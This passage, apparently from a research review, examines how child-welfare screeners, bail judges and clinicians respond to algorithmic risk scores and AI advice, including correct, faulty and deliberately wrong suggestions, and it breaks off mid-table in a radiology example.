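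Fogliato and colleagues suggest another way the tool may have influenced decisions even when its score was wrong. Most referrals that lost their flag still had a fairly high score, so screeners received some warning. Screeners had also attended a three-hour training session and then worked every day with scores built from family history, which may have led them to give more weight to that history when they read the records.

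This would resolve the puzzle, because the two findings come from different versions of the counterfactual test. Comparing decisions before and after August 2016 is a form of withholding, where the alternative is no tool. The fault is more like reversal, because it changed the score but left the tool in place. Installing a tool can change how people decide even if changing one of its scores would have made little difference.

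### How the 2022 analysis changed the picture

The 2020 study mostly compared raw percentages. In 2022 the team used a regression on 23,626 referrals from before and after the tool's introduction, controlling for the month, the screener and the type of allegation.

In the earlier study, screening appeared to follow the score more closely across much of the scale. In the regression, the change was concentrated among referrals that should have had a flag. For other referrals, an extra point on the correct score had about the same relation to the decision before and after the tool was introduced, although a further check suggested that the score had some added effect in its upper range.

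The analysis also exposed a serious problem with treating the fault as an experiment. The referrals that the software scored too low were probably more serious than others with the same correct score. If screeners gave the displayed score any weight, they should have screened in these underestimated referrals less often than the others, and if they ignored it, equally often. Instead, the odds of screening in (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not) were about 1.7 times as high for the underestimated referrals, which a low score is unlikely to have caused. Among referrals sent for investigation, the odds that the county offered services or reopened an old case were about 2.8 times as high for the underestimated ones.

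This is to be expected from a fault that replaced records with zeros, because it could only erase information about families who had some on file. Maryland's copying errors were much closer to random, whereas the wrong scores in Allegheny County disproportionately affected families that a screener would have had other reasons to investigate.

The 60% and 30% figures are therefore consistent with considerable influence. Suppose screeners would have screened in 75 of every 100 underestimated referrals if they had seen the correct scores, and the low scores reduced this to 60. The fault would then have prevented 15 investigations, and the data would still show 60% against 30%. Fogliato and colleagues conclude that screeners avoided errors of omission. Their evidence rules out blind following, but it does not show that the low scores did no harm. A better test would be to find similar referrals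 from before August 2016 and check how often screeners investigated them without any score. That would require reproducing the fault on the older referrals, which neither the county nor the researchers managed to do.

The results for wrongly shown flags suggest a slight automation bias. The odds of being screened in were about 2.4 times as high for referrals with a mistaken flag as for comparable referrals without one. The investigations that followed led to services or a reopened case less often than in similar referrals, as would be expected if the flag had prompted some unnecessary investigations. With only 41 wrongly flagged referrals, neither result met the researchers' stricter-than-usual standard for statistical significance.

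The finding is compatible with the 2020 study's figures of 57% and 66%. Those figures compare wrongly flagged referrals with flagged referrals in general, to measure how well screeners told wrong flags from right ones. The regression tests whether a wrong flag influenced the decision, by comparing wrongly flagged referrals with similar referrals that had no flag. Screeners may have doubted the wrong flags more than the right ones and still have investigated some families only because a flag appeared. The data cannot show whether those flags persuaded screeners or made it more trouble to disagree.

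The 2022 paper also allows a rough test of the screeners' own influence. Fogliato and colleagues calculated which referrals would have been screened in if the tool had selected the highest-scoring ones by itself, at the same overall rate. It would have selected 66% of the referrals involving Black children and 51% of the others. The screeners selected 62% and 53%, so the gap was nine points instead of 15, the same as before the county began using the tool. Removing the screeners would therefore have changed which families the county investigated, but these figures do not show which set of decisions would have protected children better.

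### Experienced and newer screeners

Many of the screeners had learned the job before the tool was introduced, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether people who started later would be as willing to depart from its score. Cheng and Chouldechova studied 76 screeners. Eleven had handled at least 300 referrals both before and after the tool was introduced, 16 had started afterwards and handled at least 300, and the other 49 were mostly temporary staff.

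The newer screeners' decisions followed the score slightly more closely. Among otherwise similar referrals, their screening-in rate rose 1.1 percentage points with each extra point on the shown score, compared with 0.8 for experienced screeners. The experienced group also screened in more referrals at every score. Supervisors said they sometimes gave harder cases to experienced staff, which may partly explain that group's higher rate.

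The three groups hardly differed in how they handled wrong scores. Among referrals without a flag, experienced screeners were 14 percentage points more likely to screen in a referral whose displayed score was too low than a correctly scored one with the same displayed score. The difference was 15 points for newer screeners and 14 for temporary staff. No group was reliably less likely to screen in a referral whose score was too high.

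That asymmetry suggests that screeners did not ignore the score altogether. Among referrals with the same displayed score, an overestimated one has a lower correct score than a correctly scored one, so someone deciding from the file alone should screen it in less often. The inflated scores may have led screeners to screen in more referrals. The evidence is not conclusive, because the overestimated referrals may have been more serious than their correct scores implied.

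Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that underestimates may be easier to notice, or that staff would rather investigate too often than miss a child in danger. Both explanations are plausible. A long history in the file would give a screener reason to doubt a score of 5, but a score of 15 with little in the file might only mean that the tool used information the screener doesn't have. If staff generally prefer caution, the same pattern would appear even if nobody noticed an error.

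### Recorded discussions in another county

The Allegheny studies use screeners' decisions to infer how screeners interpreted the scores. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers discussing scores from a different tool, the Decision Aide in Douglas County, Colorado. Its scores also run from 1 to 20 and predict whether the county will remove the child from home within two years, but they do not oblige caseworkers to do anything.

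Teams of caseworkers in Douglas County read the family's history and the new report, discussed them and reached a provisional decision. Teams that the county had randomly assigned to see a risk score opened it only after that. The transcripts cover 207 referrals from 41 meetings, and only some of those referrals went to teams with access to the tool.

Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and mostly disregarded those in the middle. One called a 12 "a very neutral number". They accepted scores that matched their decision, and Eiermann and colleagues did not observe anyone questioning such a score. They usually explained away scores that differed from their decision. In one exchange, a caseworker guessed that the score would be 8, learned that it was 15, and stuck with 8.

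Some of the screeners' objections were sound. The tool used nothing from the new report, so its score could not reflect a recent injury or a divorce that had led a parent to drink. Others rested on false beliefs about the tool, such as that it counted parents' criminal records. Eiermann and colleagues found only two referrals in which a score changed the decision. In both, the team had meant to screen the referral out but reconsidered after seeing a high score (16 in one case and 20 in the other).

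These discussions suggest a less flattering reading of the Allegheny results. A caseworker who dismisses every score that contradicts her will override correct scores as well as wrong ones. If Allegheny's screeners worked this way, they would have done well during the fault without detecting any errors. If they found shown scores of 11 to 15 uninformative and decided from the file, that could also explain the sharp difference at those scores between underestimated referrals and the rest.

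The comparison is limited because Douglas County's teams decided together, knew researchers were recording them, and had only recently started to use the tool. But the special attention to high scores does not seem unique to Douglas County. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* describes a randomised evaluation in a third county, Northampton, where giving supervisors access to a score increased foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others.

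### Independent access to the records

Allegheny's screeners may have corrected the low scores or disregarded them, but either was possible only because they had another way to learn about the family. De-Arteaga and colleagues consider this a key reason for the results. Screeners had the call and the records as well as the score, and many had practice interpreting the records without a score. Someone who received only the score could not have known that a 12 should have been an 18.

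To catch an error in the machine's information, a person needs information that does not contain the same error. In Allegheny County, the fault arose between the databases and the tool, so the records that screeners read were unaffected. If a clerk had never entered an earlier referral, both the tool and the file would have lacked it, and the screener could have learned of it only from the caller. An organisation that relies on a reviewer to catch mistakes therefore has to ask, for each kind of mistake, which of her sources would still be right.

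The tool showed neither an explanation of its score nor the data behind it. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that displaying the data could have made errors easier or harder to catch. A screener who saw "earlier referrals: 0" beside a family she knew well might have discovered the fault within days. She might also have trusted the list and stopped opening the file, making her more likely to miss children whose risk the tool had underestimated.

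People who have access to the facts may not use them to correct a machine's errors. Screeners had the same records when scores were too high, but showed little sign of adjusting for those errors. Maryland's judges had the relevant facts on the worksheet and still gave weight to miscopied ranges. One difference is that Allegheny's screeners saw the score only after taking the call and entering the referral, when many had probably already formed a view of the family. The studies cannot separate the effect of that order from the effect of having the records.

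## Bail judges with and without a risk report

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, randomly assigned whether the judge saw a risk report in each case, whereas the studies in Maryland and Allegheny County relied on unplanned errors. Software computed a report for every case, so the researchers knew what it recommended even when the judge didn't see it. They could therefore measure how often the judge would agree with the software without seeing its report.

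### The trial in Dane County

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, studied first court appearances, where a judge sets the conditions for leaving jail before trial. The judge can accept a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or require cash bail. For Dane County, "release" below means a signature bond. This is approximate, since some people pay their cash bail and go home, while some with signature bonds stay in jail because immigration or another authority has asked for a hold.

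The report, called the Public Safety Assessment, uses a person's age and nine facts about their criminal history, but not race or gender. It scores the risks of missing a court date and of committing a new crime on six levels each, and it flags a raised risk of violent crime. Imai (2025), one of the researchers, explained the scoring rule in a talk with the same title as the paper. For example, a 30-year-old man might have another charge pending, one earlier misdemeanour conviction and one missed court date in the past two years. For the risk of missing court, these add one, one and two points, which puts him on level four. For the risk of a new crime, they add three, one and one, which is also level four. A fixed formula then combines the scores with other considerations, such as local resources, and recommends release or cash bail.

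Chance decided case by case, from mid-2017 to 2019, whether the judge received the report. The published data cover 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present their results as an illustration of their method rather than the trial's final findings. Imai's talk gives the counts:

| | Software recommended release | Software recommended cash bail |
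|---|---|---|
| **Judge did not see the report** | | |
| Released | 510 | 195 |
| Cash bail | 89 | 149 |
| **Judge saw the report** | | |
| Released | 543 | 162 |
| Cash bail | 70 | 173 |

The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 659 of 943 cases (69.9%) when the judge had not seen the report, and in 716 of 948 (75.5%) when the judge had. The increase of 5.6 percentage points has a standard error of 2.0, so the data are consistent with a true increase of about two to ten points, and most of the agreement would have occurred without the report.

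The reports' influence is slightly smaller than the 5.6-point gain, because the group with reports happened to contain a few more recommendations to release, which the judge tends to agree with anyway. If both groups had the same mix of recommendations, the gain would be about 5.2 points.

### Opposite movements that cancelled

The judge released 705 people in each group. The share facing cash bail was 25.2% without the report and 25.6% with it. A county that evaluated the tool by its effect on cash bail would conclude that the judge had ignored it.

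The table shows that the judge's decisions moved toward the software's recommendations. Where the software recommended cash bail, the judge demanded it in 43.3% of cases without seeing the report and in 51.6% after seeing it. Where the software recommended release, cash bail fell from 14.9% to 11.4%. The second change is smaller, but it applies to nearly twice as many people. In 1,000 cases with the trial's mix of recommendations, the report would add about 30 demands for cash bail and remove about 22. The recorded totals differ by even less than this net increase, because the group with reports had slightly fewer recommendations for cash bail.

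The estimates for these smaller groups are less precise. The margin of error is roughly 7.5 points either way for the rise and four for the fall, so the fall on its own could be due to chance. Still, evaluations that report only average outcomes can miss this kind of pattern. Advice can change who gets cash bail without changing how many people do, much as Allegheny County's screeners investigated a different mix of families at the same overall rate.

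### What withholding leaves unknown

The trial withheld some recommendations but never reversed any, so it could not detect whether judges depended on advice that matched their own view.

Suppose that responses are monotonic, as McLaughlin and Spiess assume, so that a recommendation only ever pulls a judge towards itself. Suppose also that the decisions without a report show what the judge would decide unassisted. Her decision then matches a recommendation she has seen if she complies, and so would follow either recommendation, or if she would have reached the same answer alone:

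agreement with the report = agreement without it + cases in which she complies but would otherwise have disagreed

75.5% = 69.9% + 5.6%

The judge therefore complies in at least 5.6% of cases. She may also comply in some or all of the 69.9% where she would have agreed unassisted, but this cannot be observed because her decision would be the same either way. The total is therefore between 5.6% and 75.5%. It cannot be higher, because in the other 24.5% of cases she saw the recommendation and decided against it.

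The numbers are therefore consistent with both a judge who makes up her own mind in 94% of cases and one who would follow any recommendation in three quarters of them. A larger trial of the same kind would not distinguish between them, because more cases would only help estimate the ends of the range more precisely.

Estimating a single figure within the range requires an added assumption. Without the report, the judge disagreed with the unseen recommendation in 30.1% of cases. The report changed her decision in 5.6% of all cases, or about 19% of the cases where it could have made a visible difference. If she complied at the same rate in cases where she already agreed with the recommendation, her overall compliance would also be about 19%.

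That is a strong assumption, because agreement does not happen at random. A judge who disagrees often has a reason, such as something the defence lawyer told her about the person's family or job, and the same reason would help her resist the software's advice. This would make compliance more common where she agrees. But many agreements probably concern people whom almost anyone would release, and a report that recommended cash bail for one of them might well fail to persuade her, which would make compliance less common where she agrees. Compliance may also vary among the visible cases. The report changed about 15% of the decisions that would have gone against a recommendation of cash bail, and about 23% of those that would have gone against a recommendation of release, but the numbers are too small to show that these rates really differ.

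The assumption about unassisted decisions may also be wrong. The same judge decided cases with and without the report, and she could have learned from hundreds of reports what the software tends to recommend. If she used that knowledge when she had no report, she was partly assisted in every case, and the trial understates the tool's effect. Ben-Michael and colleagues assume that a report in one case did not affect her decisions in others, and they included only first arrests to make this more plausible.

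If monotonicity fails, the 5.6% is only the net change. The report could have moved up to 30.1% of cases from disagreement to agreement and up to 24.5% the other way, changing as many as 54.6% of decisions in total. Nothing suggests that it led the judge to disagree with it that often, but the counts alone do not rule this out. None of these figures shows whether the report changed a particular person's bail, which matters for the legal tests discussed later.

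### Whether the report made decisions more accurate

The accuracy of bail decisions is hard to measure because each decision determines which outcome can be observed, which is known as the selective labels problem. If a judge releases someone on a signature bond and that person commits a crime, the release looks like a mistake. But if the judge demands cash bail, nobody learns what the person would have done on a signature bond. Researchers therefore can't tell which demands for cash bail were needless, so they can't calculate the judge's full error rate, whether or not the judge sees the report.

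Ben-Michael and colleagues show that a randomised trial can still measure the difference between the two error rates. Suppose each group contains 1,000 people, of whom 700 would commit no new crime if released. This number is unknown, but random assignment makes it about the same in both groups. Without reports, the judge releases 520 of these 700 people and needlessly demands cash bail from the other 180. With reports, the judge releases 530 and needlessly demands cash bail from 170, so the reports prevent ten needless demands. The difference would still be ten if the unknown number were 750, because it depends only on the 520 and the 530, which are in the court records.

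Imai's counts allow a rough version of the real calculation. Without reports, the judge released 494 people who committed no new crime and 211 who did. With reports, the judge released 503 and 202. As shares of each group, needless cash bail fell by about 0.7 points and releases followed by a crime fell by 1.1, for a total improvement of about 1.7 points, with a margin of error of about seven points either way. The researchers' own estimates, which adjust for the features of each case, also show no significant change in either kind of error.

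This does not show that the report fails to help. If the report changed 5.6% of decisions, it could have lowered the error rate by at most 5.6 percentage points, even if every change corrected a mistake. A trial of this size could easily miss an improvement that small. The better evidence against a large benefit is that the report changed so few decisions.

The researchers also define "error" narrowly. They compare each decision with what the person would do if released, and ignore whether cash bail would have prevented the crime. Cash bail therefore counts as the correct decision for someone who would offend with or without it.

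Earlier studies of the same tool had conflicting results. In the supplement to *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael and colleagues list four before-and-after comparisons. Two found that release without payment rose by 20 and 11 points with no matching change in misconduct. A third found less misconduct, and a fourth found a temporary rise in releases and a lasting rise in missed court dates. At least three of these studies evaluated packages of reforms, so they cannot isolate the tool's effect.

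The researchers know of only one earlier randomised trial of a risk tool at the bail stage. It combined a simple tool with telephone reminders, and release without payment rose from 14% to 60%. Here again, the tool's effect can't be separated from that of the other measures. The low starting rate also matters, because a court that releases 14% of people without payment has far more decisions left to change than one that already releases three quarters.

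### The judge compared with the rule alone

The trial also measures the judge's own influence, and this measurement needs no extra assumptions. If the county had carried out every recommendation automatically, 232 of the 948 decisions that the judge made with a report would have been different. The county would have required cash bail from 162 people whom the judge released, and it would have released 70 people whom the judge required to pay cash bail.

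It is harder to tell whether those 232 departures improved the decisions, because of selective labels. Nobody knows how the 70 would have behaved on a signature bond, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only bound the difference between the judge and the rule. The bounds were narrow enough to show that the rule alone would have led to unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did. They found no clear difference in how often releases were followed by a new crime.

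Whether the judge or the rule did better therefore depends on how bad one thinks each error is. If a needless demand for cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a crime, the judge deciding without reports did better than the rule. Below that ratio, the data do not show which did better, but they did not favor the rule at any weighting the researchers tried. The researchers also asked Llama 3, a language model now well out of date, to decide from the same facts, and it too was harsher than the judge.

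Some of the judge's advantage may come from being more lenient than a strict formula. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) found that, in a different setting, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of them did no better than if they had overridden it at random. A judge's record against one formula is therefore a poor guide to what people add to algorithms in general.

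### Kentucky and the recommended action

In Dane County, the judge received the scores and the recommended action together, so the trial cannot show which of them influenced the judge. A score gives information about the person, while a recommendation adds a view of how much risk is acceptable, so the same score can lead to different recommendations. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a change in Kentucky law to separate their effects.

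Kentucky has used formulas to assess defendants since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges' decisions about bail*. Albright studied the version in force from March 2011 to mid-2013, in which court officers gave each defendant a score from 0 to 24. Scores of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 or more high. The officer then described the case by telephone to a judge, who decided within minutes. The officer could mention the risk level but not the score.

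From 8 June 2011, a new law recommended that judges not require money bail from defendants at low or moderate risk. It did not change how officers calculated the risk, and it made no recommendation for those at high risk. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

The recommendation was much more lenient than the judges had been. It covered about 90% of cases, but judges had previously set bail without money in only 32%. To match existing practice, the legislature would have had to set the cutoff at 4 points instead of 14. Albright uses this to show that the cutoff was a policy choice and did not follow from the predictions.

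She compared about 131,000 cases from before and after the change, leaving out offences for which the same law told police to stop making arrests. High-risk cases received no recommendation in either period, so they indicate what would have happened to the others without one. Relative to them, bail without money became 15 percentage points more common in low- and moderate-risk cases, from a base of 31%. Its use rose at every risk score from 0 to 13.

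The law also required officers to tell judges the risk level, which they had sometimes left out before, so this new information could have caused part of the rise. Albright checked this in two ways.

Her first check compares people with 13 and 14 points, who are about equally risky. After June 2011, only those with 13 points got a recommendation, and people just below the cutoff were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get bail without money than people just above it. Before June, the gap was already 6.5 percentage points, partly because judges heard "moderate" instead of "high" and partly because people just above the cutoff more often had a felony conviction. Subtracting the earlier gap from the later one leaves 6.2 percentage points.

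Albright estimated how often officers had mentioned the risk level before the law by looking at the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. Being on the low side raised the chance of bail without money by 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it. If the label had the same effect whenever judges heard it, they had heard it in about 80% of the earlier cases (7.9 ÷ 9.9). After allowing for the other 20%, the recommendation itself had an effect of 4.6 to 6.2 points. Only 16% of people just above the line received bail without money, so the recommendation increased that share by 30–40% for borderline cases. These ranges do not include sampling error, which is considerable because Albright had less than three months of data from before the law.

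For her second check, she looks at people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk points, about 7% of cases. A judge can see without a formula that such a person is low-risk, so the label should add almost nothing. The share given bail without money still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

The effect in Kentucky was 15 percentage points, compared with 3.4 points after recommendations to release in Dane County, but Kentucky's judges had far more decisions to change. They had required money in 69% of low- and moderate-risk cases, so the 15-point rise means that they changed about 22% of those decisions. The Dane County judge had demanded cash bail in 14.9% of the cases where the software recommended release, and the report changed about 23% of those decisions. The two shares are this close partly by luck, because Dane County's numbers are small. Still, the comparison shows that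 an effect in percentage points depends on how much people disagreed with the advice beforehand, as well as on how willing they were to follow it.

Kentucky's judges still required money bail in more than half of the cases where the law recommended against it. A 2018 American Constitution Society brief on Kentucky and Virginia reports that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed risk tools' recommendations, and that the tools had little or no effect on incarceration rates in either state. The incarceration finding is compatible with Albright's result if many people who no longer had to post money would have posted it and gone home anyway.

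### Influence through blame

A judge who already knows the risk level learns little about the defendant from a recommendation based on it. Albright argues that the recommendation affects decisions by changing how much blame the judge risks for a mistake. If a person commits a crime after lenient bail, the public may blame the judge, but a judge who followed a recommendation can shift blame to the legislature.

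The model in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, mentioned earlier, rests on a similar idea. Let *J* be the cost to the judge of jailing someone who would have behaved well, and *R* the cost of releasing someone who then offends. If the judge thinks the person will offend with probability *p*, she expects to lose *pR* by releasing and (1 − *p*)*J* by jailing. She should therefore release when

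*p* ≤ *J* / (*J* + *R*)

Now suppose the software recommends jail, and the judge faces an additional penalty *B* if she releases the person against this advice and the person offends. The limit falls to *J* / (*J* + *R* + *B*). With *J* = 1 and *R* = 4, she releases anyone whose risk is 20% or less when there is no additional penalty, but if *B* = 5, the limit falls to 10%. Suppose she has considered all the software's information and puts a defendant's risk at 15%. She would release him if she had the same information without the recommendation, but she jails him because the software recommended it.

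The model also allows for an extra penalty to the judge for jailing someone against a recommendation to release. The paper argues that this penalty may often be smaller, because nobody sees how a jailed person would have behaved if released. This missing information, which researchers call the selective labels problem, therefore protects cautious judges from criticism.

For the same reason, a penalty for departing from the recommendation does not convincingly explain what happened in Kentucky, where the recommendation was to be lenient. Albright's version fits better, because in it a release that goes wrong hurts the judge less if she was following the recommendation. If *R* falls from 4 to 2, the limit rises from 20% to 33%, and the judge releases a person with a 25% risk whom she would have held before.

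Fear of blame can keep a judge from using what she knows. In one of the paper's examples, a defendant will offend exactly when two random numbers between 0 and 1 add up to at least 1. The judge sees one number and the software has the other, and the software recommends jail when its number is above one half. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the judge is wrong in 25% of cases on her own and in 12.5% with the recommendation. If fear stops her from ever releasing someone the software recommends jailing, she is wrong in 18.75% of cases and loses half the benefit of the advice.

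Advice can even make decisions worse overall. A judge who is right 90% of the time on her own would do worse if fear made her always follow software that is right 80% of the time. The paper proposes that the software stay silent when it is unsure, so that the judge has no recommendation to contradict. This withholds some information, but in the paper's model the gain can outweigh the loss. Training a judge to recognise the software's errors would not solve the problem, since she may already know that the recommendation is wrong.

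The evidence that recommendations matter is stronger than the evidence that blame is the reason. Albright's results show that new information about defendants cannot explain the whole Kentucky effect, but other explanations remain. Judges may have followed the recommendation out of respect for the legislature, or because it indicated how much risk the state would accept. Some may have found it easier to agree than to give a reason for disagreeing. Albright claims only that the results are consistent with a change in the consequences judges face for mistakes.

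*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* comes closer to testing blame directly. Judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct before trial hardly changed. An approaching election gives a judge more to lose from public criticism without improving the software's recommendations, so the pattern fits the model. But a judge who became stricter before an election would also detain more high-risk people, whatever the software recommended. A cleaner experiment would show every judge the recommendation and randomize whether anyone else could find out what it was.

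## Clinicians given deliberately wrong AI advice

Medical experiments can avoid the selective labels problem that made the bail judge's accuracy hard to measure. Researchers collect old cases in which later tests or a panel of experts have established the correct answer, attach advice to each case, and choose whether that advice is right or wrong. They then count how often clinicians reach the correct answer. When different clinicians see right and wrong advice on the same case, the experiment comes very close to reversal, which the Dane County trial did not include.

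In experiments, deliberately wrong AI advice has misled both very experienced radiologists and physicians trained to evaluate AI output. Radiologists who worked with genuine AI predictions, however, gave them too little weight, and the same person can make both mistakes.

### Mammograms with false suggestions

Radiologists sort mammograms (breast X-rays) into standard categories, called BI-RADS, that help doctors decide what to do next. Categories 1 and 2 are benign, 3 is intermediate, and 4 and 5 suggest cancer.

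In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms while a simulated system, presented as AI, suggested a category for each. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which served to establish its credibility, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

The table shows how often each group chose the correct category. The group sizes come from a Radiological Society of North America press release, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). The very experienced readers had more than 15 years of experience on average, according to the same release.

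| Readers | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the AI's suggestions were correct. A hospital that tested its staff only on such cases would not have learned how differently the groups performed when the AI was wrong.

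A reader who follows the suggestion is right only when the suggestion is right, so the gap between the two columns estimates how often the suggestion decided whether the reader was correct. The estimate is 60% of cases for inexperienced readers, 57% for moderately experienced readers and 37% for very experienced readers. This assumes that the mammograms with wrong suggestions were no harder to read than the others. A difference in difficulty could explain part of the fall in inexperienced readers' accuracy from 80% to 20%, but probably not all of it.

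Inexperienced readers were especially likely to follow suggestions that were too high. They averaged 4.0 on the researchers' measure of upward bias, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced readers and 1.2 for very experienced ones.

Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment has no unassisted decisions. It shows the total difference between the effects of right and wrong advice, but not how much of that difference came from right advice helping and how much from wrong advice hurting.

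A smaller experiment fills part of this gap. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery), once with AI and once without. The AI raised false alarms on some of the scans. Inexperienced readers rated those scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only seven of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers, the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. With so few readers, this does not show that experts are immune to wrong advice, and it did influence the experts in the mammography study.

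Unassisted readings also help separate bias from ordinary error. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast-imaging simulation with residents (doctors in specialist training), counted any response that matched the AI's incorrect suggestion as automation bias, even if the resident would have made the same mistake alone. In the aneurysm study, inexperienced readers saw something suspicious in 23 of 30 readings with a false alarm, compared with 11 of 30 without one.

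A larger simulated study, of 223 health professionals, had similar results. Incorrect AI advice reduced their accuracy significantly below its unassisted level, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education. The review also says that correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as probable. That would require unassisted accuracy of 10% or less, so the figure probably refers to odds.

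Wrong advice may mislead people whether or not they think a machine produced it. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy under either label. The mammography study included no suggestions labelled as coming from a human, so its results may partly reflect how radiologists respond to any second opinion.

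### Physicians trained to evaluate AI output

One response is to teach clinicians that AI makes mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output.

The trial ran from June to August 2025. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients from written descriptions, using conventional resources and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced. The physicians were randomly assigned to two groups of 22. One group received ChatGPT's recommendations unchanged, and the other received versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians graded the proposed diagnoses, the evidence for and against them,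 and the suggested next steps, without knowing which group each answer came from.

The group with sound recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and the group with flawed ones scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

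If these averages cover all six cases, they understate the effect of an error. Both groups had the same sound advice in three cases, so a 14-point difference overall would mean a difference of about 28 points in the three cases with flawed advice. Only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. Some physicians in the second group therefore probably never read the errors, and the effect on those who did would be even larger.

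The preprint concludes that the errors worsened the physicians' performance through automation bias. But, as in the mammography study, the difference in scores combines the benefit of good advice with the harm from bad advice. If these physicians would have scored 74% without ChatGPT, sound advice added about 11 points and flawed advice lowered their scores by less than one. If they would have scored 85% without it, the errors account for the whole difference. The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it cannot distinguish these possibilities. Its registered protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, nevertheless treats a larger gap in scores as a sign of stronger automation bias.

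The trial also cannot show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. Even after 20 hours of training, wrong advice could still considerably influence a diagnosis.

### Good advice that clinicians leave unused

The mammography study also contains evidence that readers rejected correct advice. The system was right in 28 of the 40 test cases, so a reader who followed every suggestion would have scored 70%. If the accuracy rates in the table apply to those 40 cases, inexperienced readers were right in about 62% of them, moderately experienced readers in about 64% and very experienced readers in about 71%. The first two groups followed most of the wrong suggestions, but they scored below 70% because they also rejected about one in five of the right ones.

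Trials with genuine AI advice have also found smaller gains than the AI's accuracy would allow. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested 50 American physicians on written cases. As *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* recounts, physicians with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. This does not prove that the physicians with access discounted its advice, because they had to write their own prompts, and many may never have received the answers that the model gave when the researchers prompted it.

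Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, removed that difficulty by displaying the AI's predictions directly. They recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 former patients. The AI gave a probability for each possible condition, and the analysis concentrates on two broad ones: cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities in or around the heart. The radiologists sometimes saw only these predictions or only the patient's clinical history, and at other times saw both or neither. Nobody falsified the predictions, so any errors were the AI's own.

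Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers asked five experienced chest specialists to estimate the probability of each condition and counted it as present if their average exceeded 50%. By this standard, the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and an ideal combination of the AI's prediction with a radiologist's own assessment would have been more accurate than 86% of them.

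Seeing the AI's predictions reduced the average distance between the radiologists' probabilities and the AI's by 18%, but it did not make the radiologists more accurate on average. Seeing the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced their average error by 4%.

As with cash bail in Dane County, opposite effects had cancelled out. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, but less accurate when its prediction fell in the middle of the range. The AI also improved accuracy for radiologists who would have been unsure on their own, and reduced it for those who would have been confident that nothing was wrong.

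### How one reader can make both mistakes

Agarwal and colleagues explain this pattern with a model of how radiologists revise their beliefs. It uses odds, meaning the probability that a condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent. In simplified form:

odds after seeing the AI = (strength of the AI's evidence)^*b* × (own odds)^*d*

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the AI is to make this prediction if the patient has the condition than if the patient doesn't. An ideal reasoner, known as a Bayesian, gives both parts their full weight, so *b* and *d* equal 1. She also counts only what the prediction adds to what she already knows.

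The researchers estimate *b* at 0.26 and *d* at 0.88, so a prediction that should multiply the odds by 16 only about doubles them. They call this underweighting "automation neglect", which is algorithm aversion in the first sense defined earlier. They also found that radiologists mistakenly treat the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, even though both are based on the same X-ray.

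A simplified example, with *b* = 1/4 and *d* = 1, shows how the two mistakes combine. Suppose that the AI either raises an alarm or does not, and that across all patients an alarm is 16 times as likely for those who have the condition. A missed case is twice as bad as a needless follow-up, which is the median ratio that the researchers inferred from radiologists' choices. The radiologist should then order a follow-up if the probability of the condition is above one third. The AI raises an alarm for two patients:

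| | The AI found a mark she overlooked | The AI reacted to a shadow she had already considered |
|---|---|---|
| Her odds before the alarm | 1 to 8 (11%) | 1 to 3 (25%) |
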